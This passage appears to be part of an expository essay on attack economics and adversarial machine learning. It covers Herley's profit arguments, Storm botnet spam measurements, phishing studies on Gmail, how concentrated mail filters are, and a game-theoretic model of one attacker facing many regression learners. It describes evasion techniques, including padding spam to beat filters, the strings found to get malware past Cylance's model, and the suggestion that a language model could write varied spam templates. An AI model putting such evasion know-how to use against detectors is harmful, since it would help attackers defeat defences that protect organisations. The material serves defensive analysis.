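The table follows one such curve from the 2012 paper. The attacker's scores are fairly good: if you pick one profitable victim and one other person at random, the victim has the higher score nine times in ten. The last column assumes the city of a million. (Herley gives the first three points, and the fourth is calculated from the same curve.)

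| Profitable victims attacked (tp) | Other people attacked (fp) | tp/fp | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | 18.2% | 4.5 | about 2,200 |
| 34% | 1.3% | 26 | about 380 |
| 5.18% | 0.029% | 179 | 57 |
| 1.14% | 0.0022% | 526 | 20 |

Only the last row meets the requirement of one success in 20. In that row, the attacker contacts about 23 people in the whole city and finds one victim. The other 99 potential victims would have been profitable too, but he has no affordable way to find them.

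If better scores ranked a victim above a non-victim 99 times in 100, the attacker could reach about 59 of the 100 victims. But Herley points out that he might need hundreds of known victims to learn to score people that well, and he can't find hundreds of victims until he has good scores. Defenders can make this harder by setting up fake bank accounts that look profitable and waste the attacker's time.

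Another way around the problem is to get the victims to identify themselves. The Nigerian scammer in the 2012 paper's title can email everyone at almost no cost. Most of the work begins when somebody replies and the scammer has to correspond with them, perhaps for weeks. A plausible story would attract many people who work out the trick before paying, but a ridiculous one from a country known for such scams puts most of them off at the start. In an online catalogue of these emails, the money supposedly came from Nigeria in 51% of cases and from another West African country in 34%.

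Herley offers this as an explanation and doesn't test it against data on replies or profits. But if he is right, the wording of a scam email depends partly on the work the scammer has to do after it is delivered. The spam games of 2004 and 2011 leave this out because their spammer is only trying to get past the filter.

### Why many possible attacks never occur

Suppose one person in 1,000 uses their dog's name as their bank password, finding out the name of a person's dog costs $1, and getting into an account yields $100. Attacking 1,000 people then costs $1,000 and brings in $100. An attacker who did this for a living would go bankrupt, even though the attack would seem easy to anyone who heard about the one account that opened.

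The example comes from *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), though the numbers here are invented. The paper tries to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a typical year. Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks a whole population faces a "sum-of-effort" defence, because the attack has to pay for itself on average over everyone it is tried on. Security researchers, by contrast, often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. The 999 people who don't use the dog's name protect the one who does, which is another externality. If enough people adopted the same bad habit, the attack would become profitable and would reach all of them.

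People are also safer when they fall for different attacks. In the 2012 paper, Herley considers an attacker who does best by attacking 34% of the profitable victims. He then divides the same victims into 20 equal groups, each of which falls for a different attack. Each person is still as vulnerable as before, but the victims of any one attack are now a twentieth as common, and the attacker does best by attacking only about 2% of them.

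This calculation doesn't apply directly to organisations with different spam filters, because it assumes that every attempt costs something and that the attacker can rank the victims of each attack equally well. Sending spam to another recipient costs almost nothing, and when filters differ, the spammer mainly needs extra padding or extra templates.

### What rivals do to the returns

Now suppose a second attacker arrives in the city and uses the same signs to choose targets. Both contact the same 23 people and find the same victim. Together they have made 46 attempts for one success, when they needed one success in every 20. They can avoid each other by moving down the list, but people further down are less likely to be profitable. According to Herley's *Small World*, several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and the loss grows as victims get rarer.

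Attackers also compete after the theft. If mules are scarce, stealing more passwords only lowers the price of a password. Herley argues in the 2010 paper that scalable attacks turn whatever they steal into a commodity in this way. A spammer can respond to lower prices by sending more messages, which cost little, but a targeted attacker has to spend an hour on each victim. Falling prices therefore push targeted attackers toward victims whom mass attackers can't exploit as fully.

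A large volume of spam is therefore poor evidence that spam pays well, and measured returns have been small. The number of attacks a learner receives also doesn't show that anyone is targeting it in particular.

### Attackers who don't need a profit

The profit condition doesn't apply to an attacker who isn't after money. Herley describes the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. They would have had trouble making money from this. The model with one Alice and one Mallory roughly fits Honan's case.

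Governments are the more important case, since they can fund a lot of work that earns nothing. Allodi (2015) separates "dedicated" attackers, who target a particular system and may develop new attacks to get into it, from "general" ones, who reuse a handful of attacks and ignore most vulnerabilities. A 2018 blog post by Errata Security argues that many governments are not dedicated attackers in this sense, and describes Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian hacking as broad and opportunistic in general. According to the post, the Russian hackers who broke into the Democratic National Committee had tried a very wide range of targets, and the committee was one of their few successes. The post names Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as the only real example of a narrow attack that succeeded.

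That is one writer's opinion, and "only" is a strong word, since narrow attacks are the most likely to stay secret. But the Democratic National Committee case shows that an attacker with political aims can still send attacks out widely. Governments have limited staff too, so part of Herley's argument holds even without the profit motive, because there are still too few attackers to give everyone individual attention. But it no longer follows that a particular organisation is safe because attacking it would be unprofitable.

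Very valuable victims are the other exception. The profit condition still holds, but the gain is large enough to cover a lot of work. But value alone isn't enough, because the attacker also has to get the money out. Herley remarks that everyone knows who the richest people are, and attacking them is still no sure way to get rich. A company whose finance department regularly sends large payments to new suppliers may be a better target than a billionaire.

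Herley's view of what can be turned into money is also out of date. He mentioned ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one of several possible but rather poor strategies. By 2025, ransomware was the main form of attack on hospitals, according to Raff, Benaroch and Farris (discussed below). A ransom needs no money mule, because the victim makes the payment. The profit condition is unchanged, but more organisations now meet it than Herley's examples suggest.

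### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

If most learners seldom face a tailored attack, they may not need a model that can withstand one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris make this case to companies in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. A robust model, one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Training it can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

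Suppose an ordinary model is right 95% of the time, and 1% of its inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. Of 10,000 inputs, 9,900 are ordinary, and the model gets 495 of those wrong. It also gets all 100 attacks wrong, which makes 595 mistakes. A robust model that is right equally often on attacks and on ordinary inputs makes the same number of mistakes if its accuracy is 94.05%. In general, if A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the robust model can afford to lose accuracy of

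z = A × p.

Here that is 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, it is less than a tenth of a point, before counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model now, though they think all of them should plan for one in the long run.

The formula assumes that a successful attack costs no more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the ordinary model's mistakes cost the same in total as 1,495 ordinary mistakes, and a robust model needs an accuracy of only about 86.3% to break even. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a customer who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, while a fraudster has already moved the money abroad.

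They also rate how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company, based partly on their own judgement. They consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical, and white-box attacks impractical because an attacker who has stolen the model and its data probably has easier ways to do harm. But they rate evasion by an attacker with partial or no knowledge as realistic, and say a robust model would be an important defence against it. Spam and malware that get past a filter are attacks of this kind, so the paper's title is least convincing for the cases that matter most here.

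Even then, Raff and colleagues would try cheaper measures first. A company can restrict who gets to submit inputs, retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of its decisions. Checking a sample also gives the company an estimate of p, which it would otherwise have to guess. In one of their eight case studies, attackers used fake video to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition system and stole $77 million. They recommend that such an office register people in person and give them cryptographic keys.

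Raff and colleagues do recommend work on robustness for governments and their suppliers, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also recommend it for models that attackers can take apart on their own computers, such as the one in the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers studied the product and found strings of text that made it treat a file as harmless. Adding these strings to malicious files got them past it. This is the good word attack again, and Raff and colleagues say that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies.

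An attack tailored to one learner can also scale, as in the Cylance case. The attacker has to find the strings only once and can then use them against every customer who runs the same model. A filter shared by a hundred thousand organisations can be worth studying even if no single organisation would be worth an hour of the attacker's time.

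## Spam campaigns as measured: the Storm botnet and Gmail

The 350 million emails in Herley's comparison appear to come from a real campaign that researchers watched from the inside in spring 2008. The sender was Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm appeared in 2006, was one of the main sources of spam by 2007, and became inactive in September 2008.

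Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, followed nearly half a billion of Storm's messages from the command to send them through to attempted purchases. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2009), in *Spamcraft*, collected the botnet's instructions for most of a year. These are old measurements of a single botnet, and Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their sales figures to other spam. But they show what one sender sent to everybody, which can't be seen from a collection of mail received in one place.

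### From one template to millions of messages

An infected computer, or bot, requested work from Storm's operators through other infected computers. It received a template, several dictionaries (lists of words and phrases), and about 1,000 email addresses. It then made a separate message for each address, tried to deliver the messages, and reported which deliveries succeeded.

The template was a form letter with gaps, each containing a short command that made the bot insert random characters, a date, or a random entry from a dictionary. In one template from February 2008, the subject line came from a dictionary of headlines such as "Get Facebook's FBI Files". The body was another headline from the same dictionary, followed by a link whose domain name came from a second dictionary. Two recipients of the same campaign would therefore rarely receive identical messages.

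Kreibich and colleagues wrote a program that posed as a bot and requested new instructions every 15 seconds. They found 94 types of campaign, and across all their data Storm targeted more than 630 million addresses. Nearly half of the campaign types used a single template, and all but one template used a dictionary. The pharmacy campaigns used almost 70,000 templates, but these contained only ten message bodies, and over 99% of the variety in the headers came from a changing number in the message's identifier. Kreibich and colleagues concluded that Storm worked on this scale "without requiring truly sophisticated mechanisms".

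The operators took little care over who received the messages. Bots searched the infected computers for any text that looked like an email address, and the resulting lists included file names ending in .jpg and .dll. The researchers planted their own addresses among those the bots had collected, and five days later the pharmacy campaign was targeting some of them. Some campaigns did aim at particular countries. One series of job advertisements went mostly to Canadian addresses, and an appeal to found a new Ukrainian political party went mostly to Ukrainian ones.

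Job advertisements made up 79 of the 188 campaign runs. They recruited mules to forward money or goods, which fits Herley's claim that mules are scarcer than stolen passwords.

These are generic attacks, since the operators made each template once and every bot filled it in the same way, whichever filter the recipient used. Nine runs, however, went to far fewer addresses than the others, and Kreibich and colleagues believe they were short tests of whether a message would get past filters. A spammer who tests in this way is responding only to the filters on the accounts he tests.

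### What got through, and where

To measure the results, Kanich and colleagues ran eight of the bots that relayed instructions to other bots. They changed the links in the spam to point to harmless copies of Storm's websites, and added their own test addresses to the mailing lists. Apart from the test messages, Storm would have sent the same spam without the researchers' involvement. One of the three campaigns advertised a pharmacy, and the other two tried to trick people into installing Storm.

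| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 23.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 38.7 million addresses for April Fool.)

The pharmacy campaign led to one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million addresses. The 28 attempted purchases were worth $2,731.88, but the copied site showed an error at checkout, so nobody knows how many of these people would have paid. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they were handling about 1.5% of Storm's bots, which suggests that the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day. Hiring someone else to send the 350 million messages would have cost more than $25,000 at the prices reported at the time, so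 they suspect that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves.

Most messages never reached a filter, because the address was invalid or the server refused mail from the sending computer. The researchers could measure how the rest were filtered only where they had test accounts. The table shows how many of every million messages sent to these accounts reached the inbox. Barracuda is a commercial filter that the researchers' university department used, on a slightly more permissive setting than the default.

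| Filter | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda | 1,310 | not tested | 83 |
| Gmail | 68 | 18 | 23 |
| Yahoo | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Hotmail | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Barracuda let the pharmacy spam through 19 times as often as Gmail did, but the April Fool spam only about four times as often. Kanich and colleagues say that results from one short period shouldn't be used to rank the services. The results do show that two filters can let the same template through at very different rates, and that the size of the gap depends on the template.

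The spammer didn't see these numbers. Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail at the server, so the bot recorded a failure. Gmail accepted much of what Storm sent it and filed it as junk later, so the bot recorded a success.

Most of the visitors to the pharmacy site probably had weaker spam filters than Gmail's. If every filter had let through as little as Gmail's, the campaign would have reached about 24,000 inboxes, and the 10,522 visits would mean that almost half of the people who got the message clicked on it, which is hard to believe. At Barracuda's rate, the campaign would have reached about 455,000 inboxes, and one person in 43 would have clicked. This calculation is rough, and test accounts may not behave exactly like real ones.

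Data on 10,879 email domains support this. Kanich and colleagues compared how much spam each domain accepted from a bot before and after the bot appeared on the Composite Blocking List, a shared list of computers that have sent mail to mailboxes set up to catch spam. Some domains refused nearly all of Storm's mail from the start. Others refused it once the bot was listed, and for others the listing made no difference. Many domains that each received little spam seemed to have no effective protection.

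So Storm's operators probably earned most of their money from recipients with poor filters, although they had more to gain from beating a good one. Gmail had about 3% of the addresses, or 11 million in the pharmacy campaign. If a quarter of those could receive mail, a template that beat Gmail's filter would have reached about six times as many inboxes as the whole campaign at Barracuda's rate.

### One captured bot and everyone else's filter

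The Composite Blocking List lets one victim's experience protect another. Of the bots that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on it at some point, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Lists of domain names that appear in spam worked even faster, with one listing a new pharmacy domain an average of 18 minutes after its first use. Storm still used each domain for an average of 5.6 days, which suggests that not every filter consulted the list.

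A list of sending computers misses newly infected ones, and a list of links misses spam that contains none. Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Botnet Judo*, instead shared a description of the message itself. They ran bots on computers they controlled, collected the spam the bots tried to send, and inferred the template behind it. Other people's filters can then block the campaign before receiving a single copy.

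Suppose a captured bot tries to send these four messages (the example is invented):

- Click to claim your prize with code QZKF before midnight
- Click to claim your voucher with code MBWT before midnight
- Click to claim your prize with code XHDR before midnight
- Click to claim your refund with code PJLC before midnight

The program first looks for stretches of at least six characters that appear in every message, in the same order. Here it finds "Click to claim your", "with code" and "before midnight", and treats them as fixed text.

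It then has to decide what fills each gap. The first gap contains "prize", "voucher" and "refund". These could be the whole dictionary or only part of it, and a pattern that lists only these three words would miss a later message that offers a "discount". Let f be the share of messages that contain the rarest word seen so far, and m the number of messages. If there were one more word, at least as common as the rarest one, the chance that it hadn't appeared yet would be at most

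(1 + f)^−m.

With f = 1/4 and m = 4, this is 0.41, so the dictionary may well be incomplete. The program accepts a list of words only when the figure falls below 0.01, which takes 21 messages if the rarest word still appears in a quarter of them. A dictionary of 100 equally common phrases needs at least about 460 messages.

If a gap fails this test, the program splits its contents at any punctuation marks they share and tests each piece. It treats whatever is left as random characters. All the codes have four letters, so the pattern allows any four letters there. After enough messages, the program arrives at

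Click to claim your (prize, voucher or refund) with code (any four letters) before midnight.

It discards a pattern that has neither fixed text nor a complete dictionary, because such a pattern could match ordinary mail. It also handles dates separately, because a pattern that included today's date as fixed text would stop working tomorrow.

The program ignores new messages that match a pattern it already has. If a message matches only the fixed text, the program uses it to update the dictionaries. It groups the remaining messages by the text they share and builds a new pattern once it has enough of them, usually 100.

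The padding that beats the four-word filter doesn't help against this method. Adding "Good to see you at the meeting. Regards." to every message lowers the score at the law firm, but the padding gives the program more fixed text to match.

The most realistic test used patterns from one bot to block spam from other bots in the same botnet. The table shows the share of spam that the patterns missed, including everything that arrived before a pattern was ready. In the last column, the filter waited for 500 more messages to arrive before classifying each one.

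| Botnet | Other bots tested | Missed, immediate decision | Missed, delayed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 1 | 0.13% | 0% |
| Mega-D | 1 | 0.13% | 0% |
| Gheg | 5 | 1.13% | 0.89% |
| Rustock | 3 | 1.03% | 0.78% |

None of these patterns matched any of about a million legitimate messages. Patterns from an older sample of Rustock spam matched a few, at most one in 12,500 when the patterns also checked the message headers.

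Short messages made up almost entirely of dictionary phrases were harder to catch. Pitsillidis and colleagues generated spam from Storm's own templates, including some that promoted cheap shares and contained no links. With 1,000 examples of each template, the patterns missed 0.21% of the share spam. With 100 examples, they missed 45%, because the program found no safe pattern for nearly half of the templates. With 100 examples, they still caught all of the pharmacy spam and the spam that spread Storm.

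An ordinary Bayesian filter, trained on more than a thousand recent spam messages from general sources, was also tested on 5,180 messages from another botnet, Waledac. It gave 96% of them a spam score of 0 out of 100 and none a score above 50, because the new campaign didn't use the words the filter had learned. A learner in this position has to wait for its own users to receive the spam, unless somebody else has already seen it.

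Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010) quotes Michael O'Reirdan, the chairman of an industry group on email abuse, who thought that even a one-minute delay in producing a pattern was long enough for "a very substantial spam campaign". He was right in absolute numbers. The bots in the test sent between 118 and 194 messages a minute, so 10,000 of them could send more than a million in that time. But at a steady rate, the first minute of a two-hour run contains less than 1% of its messages. About two-thirds of Storm's runs were shorter than two hours, although the pharmacy runs lasted for months. A mail provider can also remove unopened messages after delivery.

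A more serious limit is that the method relies on many bots using the same few templates at about the same time. The botnets in the test did this, apart from short delays when they switched templates. A spammer could give every bot its own template, but somebody would have to write thousands of templates with little text in common, unless a language model wrote them.

The two-player model can't represent this defence because it has no other victim to warn the learner. The learner can study its own mail or make assumptions about how the attacker will respond to its filter. With several learners, the law firm benefits if the hospital shares what it has received, but the hospital's work in collecting and sharing it mostly benefits others. This is also an externality, but a helpful one, so people usually do less of the work than would be good for everyone together.

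### Smaller campaigns against Gmail users

Storm was a single botnet, and drug advertisements are a fairly harmless kind of spam. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 1.2 billion phishing and malware emails sent to Gmail users. The attacks reached an average of 17.0 million users a week, according to a passage from the study quoted by Security Affairs, and the median campaign lasted one day.

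Most campaigns reached fewer than 1,000 Gmail users. SecurityWeek's *Vast majority phishing and malware campaigns are small scale and short lived* reports that this was true of 91% of the 406,002 phishing campaigns and 99% of the 1,724,160 malware campaigns. Campaigns averaged about 560 messages, compared with the hundreds of millions in Storm's pharmacy campaign.

The two studies don't show that spam campaigns shrank between 2008 and 2020, because they covered different kinds of attack and the Gmail figures leave out users of other providers. The number of campaigns also depends on how different two messages must be to count as separate campaigns, so a sender who changes the text every few hundred messages may appear as thousands of small campaigns.

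Still, small campaigns leave less time to learn from early victims. If a filter needs 100 copies to recognise a template, it misses a negligible part of a campaign of 350 million messages but more than a sixth of a campaign of 560. A firm that receives only one or two of the 560 can't work out the template. Gmail receives all of them, so it can do internally much of what separate organisations could do only by sharing.

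Some users were at higher risk than others, even though, according to Google, most attackers used the same English template for users in several countries. The risk was higher for people whose details had appeared in earlier data breaches, perhaps because attackers work from lists of stolen addresses, as Storm did. Help Net Security's *Which users are at higher risk of email-based phishing and malware?* reports that older people were more likely to be targets than younger ones, and Australians more likely than Americans, although the United States received the most attacks in total, 42% by Google's count.

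Herley's argument about cost would predict this use of one template for several countries. But the evidence is biased in that direction, because the study covers only campaigns that Gmail automatically blocked. It wouldn't include an attacker who wrote a single careful message to one company's accountant and got it past the filter.

### How many separate filters there are

Storm's messages went to thousands of domains, but several domains can share one learner. Twilio's *Mailbox provider statistics*, a guide for companies that send bulk email, says that Microsoft uses the same technology to judge spam at hotmail.com, outlook.com and live.com. It also says that different providers often reach different verdicts on the same mail. The filters a spammer faces should therefore be counted by provider rather than by domain.

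Many organisations also pay a provider to handle mail under their own domain name. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) identified these providers and found that a handful were dominant and growing. An article of the same name (Patringenaru, 2021) reports that the study covered hundreds of thousands of domains from 2017 to 2021, and that the provider was most likely to be Google or Microsoft except in China and Russia. UC San Diego's *Who's got your mail?* puts the growth in market share over that period at 2.3% for Google and 2.9% for Microsoft. More than a quarter of the organisations that stopped running their own mail servers moved to one of these two companies. The figures are five years old, so they don't show how concentrated mail is today.

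They also don't translate directly into a number of learners. An organisation can put another company's filter in front of Google's or Microsoft's, or change a filter's settings, as the university department did with Barracuda. When customers change the settings, one company builds the model but each customer decides how strict it is, so two filters that have learned the same things may give different verdicts on the same message.

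Suppose provider A filters mail for 40% of recipients and provider B for 30%, while 3,000 organisations share the remaining 30% equally and each run their own filter. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares, which here gives 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25, plus a negligible amount for the small organisations. Dividing 1 by this sum gives about 4, so although there are 3,002 learners, the market is by this measure about as concentrated as one with four equal providers.

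The spammer's choices look similar. One added word that gets the template past A's filter lets it reach 40% of recipients, and another that works on B adds 30%. A word that works only on the law firm, one of the 3,000, adds 0.01%. Every added word weakens the pitch, so he will probably add words for A and B and then stop. A's filter can be worth a lot of study, for the same reason that the Cylance model was worth taking apart.

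The two-player model is then a reasonable start for A. A is large enough that the spammer notices when A's filter changes, and it can see most of a campaign on its own. But the spammer must also get the same template past B, so B's filter affects what A receives.

The law firm receives templates that spammers have padded to get past A and B, and almost nothing it does to its own filter will change them. It therefore has little use for a Stackelberg game in which the spammer watches the firm's threshold and responds. A recent sample of the spam everyone else is getting would probably help it more.

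## The 2018 regression game with many learners and one attack

What the law firm receives depends on filters it doesn't own, so a model of its problem has to include the other learners. In Tong and colleagues' game, any number of learners choose their models at the same time. One attacker then looks at all the models and prepares a single attack for everyone.

The learners in this game do regression. A malware scanner, for example, might rate each file from 0 (harmless) to 10 (certainly malicious). An organisation would still need a threshold to decide which files to block, but the game models only the rating. Leaving out the threshold keeps the mathematics simple, because a small change to a file always produces a small change in its rating.

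### What each side minimises

Suppose each file in a collection is described by a list of numbers called features. X is the table of these numbers, with one row per file, and y lists the true ratings. All n learners train on the same X and y. Learner i chooses a list of weights, θᵢ, and rates a file by a weighted sum of its features, much as the four-word filter did. The learner's ratings for the whole collection are Xθᵢ.

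The attacker replaces X with an altered table X′, which is the same for every learner. The list z contains his target rating for each file, which would be low for a malicious file. The parameter β is the probability that he has altered a given file, and λ is the weight on the modification cost, as before.

Write ‖v‖² for the sum of the squares of all the entries in a list or table v. Learner i minimises

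β‖X′θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖²,

which is its squared error on altered files and on untouched ones, weighted by how common each kind is. The attacker minimises

‖X′θ₁ − z‖² + … + ‖X′θₙ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖².

Each of the first n terms measures how far one learner's ratings are from the attacker's targets. The last term is the modification cost, which appears only once because the attacker makes one change and sends the result to all n learners.

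The attacker in this game sees every learner's weights, whereas Storm's operators apparently tested their messages on a small number of accounts. Like the sender in the 2011 game, he can also choose any table X′, even if no working file has those features. His sum counts every learner equally, so a provider whose filter protects a thousand organisations must be modelled as a thousand learners with identical weights.

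### One file against one filter and against five

Take a single file with one feature, whose value is 8. Every learner gives that feature a weight of 1, so they all rate the file 8. The attacker's target is 0, and λ is 1. If he changes the feature to x′, every learner's rating becomes x′.

With one learner, the attacker's cost is

(x′)² + (8 − x′)²,

which is lowest at x′ = 4. He goes halfway to his target and stops, because any further change would cost him more than it gained. With five learners, his cost is

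5(x′)² + (8 − x′)².

With five learners, the attacker does better by lowering x′ below 4. At 4, lowering it further adds to the modification cost at a rate of 8 per unit, but it also brings each learner's rating closer to the target, which gains him 8 per unit for each learner, or 40 in total. He keeps lowering x′ until the two rates are equal, at x′ = 8/6, or about 1.33. The modification cost has then risen from 16 to about 44, but that is only about 9 per learner.

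Suppose each of the five organisations blocks any file rated above 3. The file prepared for one learner scores 4 and is blocked. The file prepared for five scores 1.33 and gets past all five filters. A worst-case defence whose limit was set for a single victim would not cover this second file.

The same method works for any number of features, files and learners. At the attacker's best choice, a small change to any entry of X′ makes no difference to his cost, so the derivative is zero:

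2Σᵢ(X′θᵢ − z)θᵢᵀ + 2λ(X′ − X) = 0.

The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each product in the sum is a table of the same shape as X. Dividing by 2 and moving everything that contains X′ to the left gives

X′(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ) = λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Because λ is positive, the matrix in brackets always has an inverse. The attacker's best response is therefore

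X* = (λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

The attacker's cost is a bowl-shaped function of X′, so this is its only minimum. In the one-feature example, the formula reduces to 8/(1 + n), which is 4 for one learner and 1.33 for five.

### Identical learners and a lower λ

If all n learners use the same weights θ, the attacker's cost is

n‖X′θ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖².

Dividing this by n doesn't change which X′ is best, and it leaves

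‖X′θ − z‖² + (λ/n)‖X′ − X‖².

This is the cost of attacking one learner when the weight on the modification cost is λ/n. So n identical learners face exactly the attack that one learner would face from someone who minded changing the file n times less. Either way, the attack moves each rating a fraction

n‖θ‖² / (λ + n‖θ‖²)

of the way from its original value to the target. In the example, that is a half for one learner, five-sixths for five, and 99% for 99.

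This result partly supports the two-player model. Suppose the law firm assumes it is the only victim and estimates λ from the attacks it has seen. If all the victims use the same model, the firm's estimate will be λ/n instead of λ, and it will still predict the next attack correctly.

The prediction fails when the firm changes its own filter. Suppose the firm halves its weight to 0.5. If it is the only victim, the attacker's best x′ rises from 4 to 6.4, because changing the file now has less effect on the rating, so he changes it less. If four other learners each keep a weight of 1, x′ rises only from 1.33 to 1.52, because the attacker is still responding mainly to them.

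Organisations that agreed to run one common model would avoid this difficulty and could use methods made for a single learner. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) solves the one-learner game with squared errors exactly by rewriting it as a search for the point on a sphere that best fits the data. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the data, whereas a method from 2020 had to solve several tens of large optimisation problems for the same game. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a further reduction in running time, especially when there are many features and most of them are zero. The organisations could use either paper's method by replacing λ with λ/n, at least if the attacker alters every file, as both papers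 assume.

The game with many learners has had less attention, and Washington University's research database lists 11 citations for the paper by Tong and colleagues.

### Overlap between models

Five learners with the same weights face a much stronger attack than one learner does. When the weights differ, we can measure the overlap between two learners as θᵢᵀθⱼ, found by multiplying their weights feature by feature and adding up the results. To keep the comparison fair, we assume every learner's weight vector has length 1, so its squared weights add up to 1. Identical learners then have an overlap of 1, while learners that rely on entirely different features have perpendicular weight vectors and an overlap of 0.

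If all the learners are perpendicular to one another, multiplying the matrix Σⱼθⱼθⱼᵀ by θᵢ just gives θᵢ back, because the overlaps with all the other learners are zero. The inverse in the best-response formula then simply divides θᵢ by λ + 1, and learner i's ratings after the attack are

X*θᵢ = (λXθᵢ + z) / (λ + 1).

This formula does not contain n, so each learner faces the same attack it would face alone. The attacker still sends one file to everyone, but he has to make a separate change for each learner, so his penalty for these changes grows as fast as his gains.

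Suppose a file has two features, each with a value of 8. The law firm looks only at the first and the hospital only at the second. With a target of 0 and λ = 1, the attacker changes both features to 4, and both learners rate the file 4. His penalty for changing the file is 32, twice what it would be if he attacked only one learner.

Real filters are unlikely to be this different, since "prize" is probably a sign of spam at both organisations. Suppose the law firm's weights are (1, 0) and the hospital's are (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. A file with features (8, 4) gets a rating of 8 from both. The attacker's best response is to change the features to about (3.08, 1.54), which both learners rate 3.08. That is worse for them than the 4 they would get with no overlap, but better than the 2.67 with identical models.

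The overlap can also be negative. If the hospital's weights are (−0.6, 0.8), both learners rate a file with features (8, 16) at 8 before the attack and 5.71 after it. They do better together than either would alone, because lowering the first feature reduces the law firm's rating but raises the hospital's. A spammer has the same problem when a word lowers one filter's spam score but raises another's.

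There is a simple formula for the case where every pair of learners has the same overlap c and all of them give the original file the same rating s. After the attack, the rating is

(λs + kz) / (λ + k), where k = 1 + (n − 1)c.

In effect, k is the number of identical learners that would lead the attacker to choose the same attack. The table shows the results for five learners, with s = 8, z = 0 and λ = 1.

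| Overlap between each pair | Equivalent number of identical learners | Rating after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.33 |

Counting organisations is therefore not enough to predict how strong a generic attack will be. A thousand organisations count as a thousand identical learners if they use the same provider's filter, but might count as only a few if their filters are unrelated.

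Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, study one learner that owns several classifiers and an attacker who doesn't know which one the learner will use. They point out that equally accurate classifiers can have very different boundaries between the classes, so a change that fools one may do nothing to another. But in their experiments with images, there was often a single small change that fooled all the classifiers.

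Their work also shows how much easier the attacker's problem is in the 2018 game because the learners predict a number. With an ordinary classifier, the attacker succeeds only if the verdict changes, so he may have to choose which learners to beat and which to give up on. Perdomo and Singer prove that finding the best choice is computationally hard in general when the number of linear classifiers grows with the number of features. In the regression game, moving any rating closer to the target helps the attacker, so he never gives up on a learner. Because his objective uses squared distances, he even puts the most effort into learners whose ratings are furthest from his target. The model therefore doesn't describe a spammer who gives up on the hospital because its filter is too hard to beat.

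### The game among the learners

Since X* is a formula in the learners' weights, it can replace X′ in each learner's cost. Brückner and Scheffer made the same substitution, but here it leaves n learners, each with a cost that depends on everyone's weights:

β‖X*θᵢ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖².

The attacker is no longer a separate player, but his reply is built into the costs. Tong and colleagues describe the equilibrium of this game as a combination of the two kinds defined earlier, in which the learners are in a Nash equilibrium with one another and together act as the leaders in a Stackelberg game against the attacker.

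The matrix inverse inside X* makes these costs difficult to work with, so they replace them with a simpler approximation:

‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + (β/λ²)‖z − y‖² Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)².

The left-hand term is the ordinary squared error on unmodified files. The rest is a penalty for exposure to attack. The penalty is larger if attacks are common, the attacker's targets are far from the true values, or files are easy to modify. It also grows with the learner's overlap with every learner, including itself.

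With a single learner, it is fairly easy to see where the penalty comes from. Suppose the model is perfectly accurate on untouched files, so that Xθ = y. The attacker moves its ratings a fraction ‖θ‖²/(λ + ‖θ‖²) of the way from y to z, so the squared error on altered files is

‖z − y‖² × ‖θ‖⁴ / (λ + ‖θ‖²)².

If the weights are small compared with λ, the denominator is close to λ². Replacing the denominator with λ² and multiplying by β gives the penalty. The derivation for several learners is longer and has gaps that the next section covers.

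Tong and colleagues prove that the approximate game has exactly one equilibrium, and that every learner uses the same weights in it. These are the weights that minimise

‖Xθ − y‖² + [β(n + 1)/(2λ²)] ‖z − y‖² (θᵀθ)².

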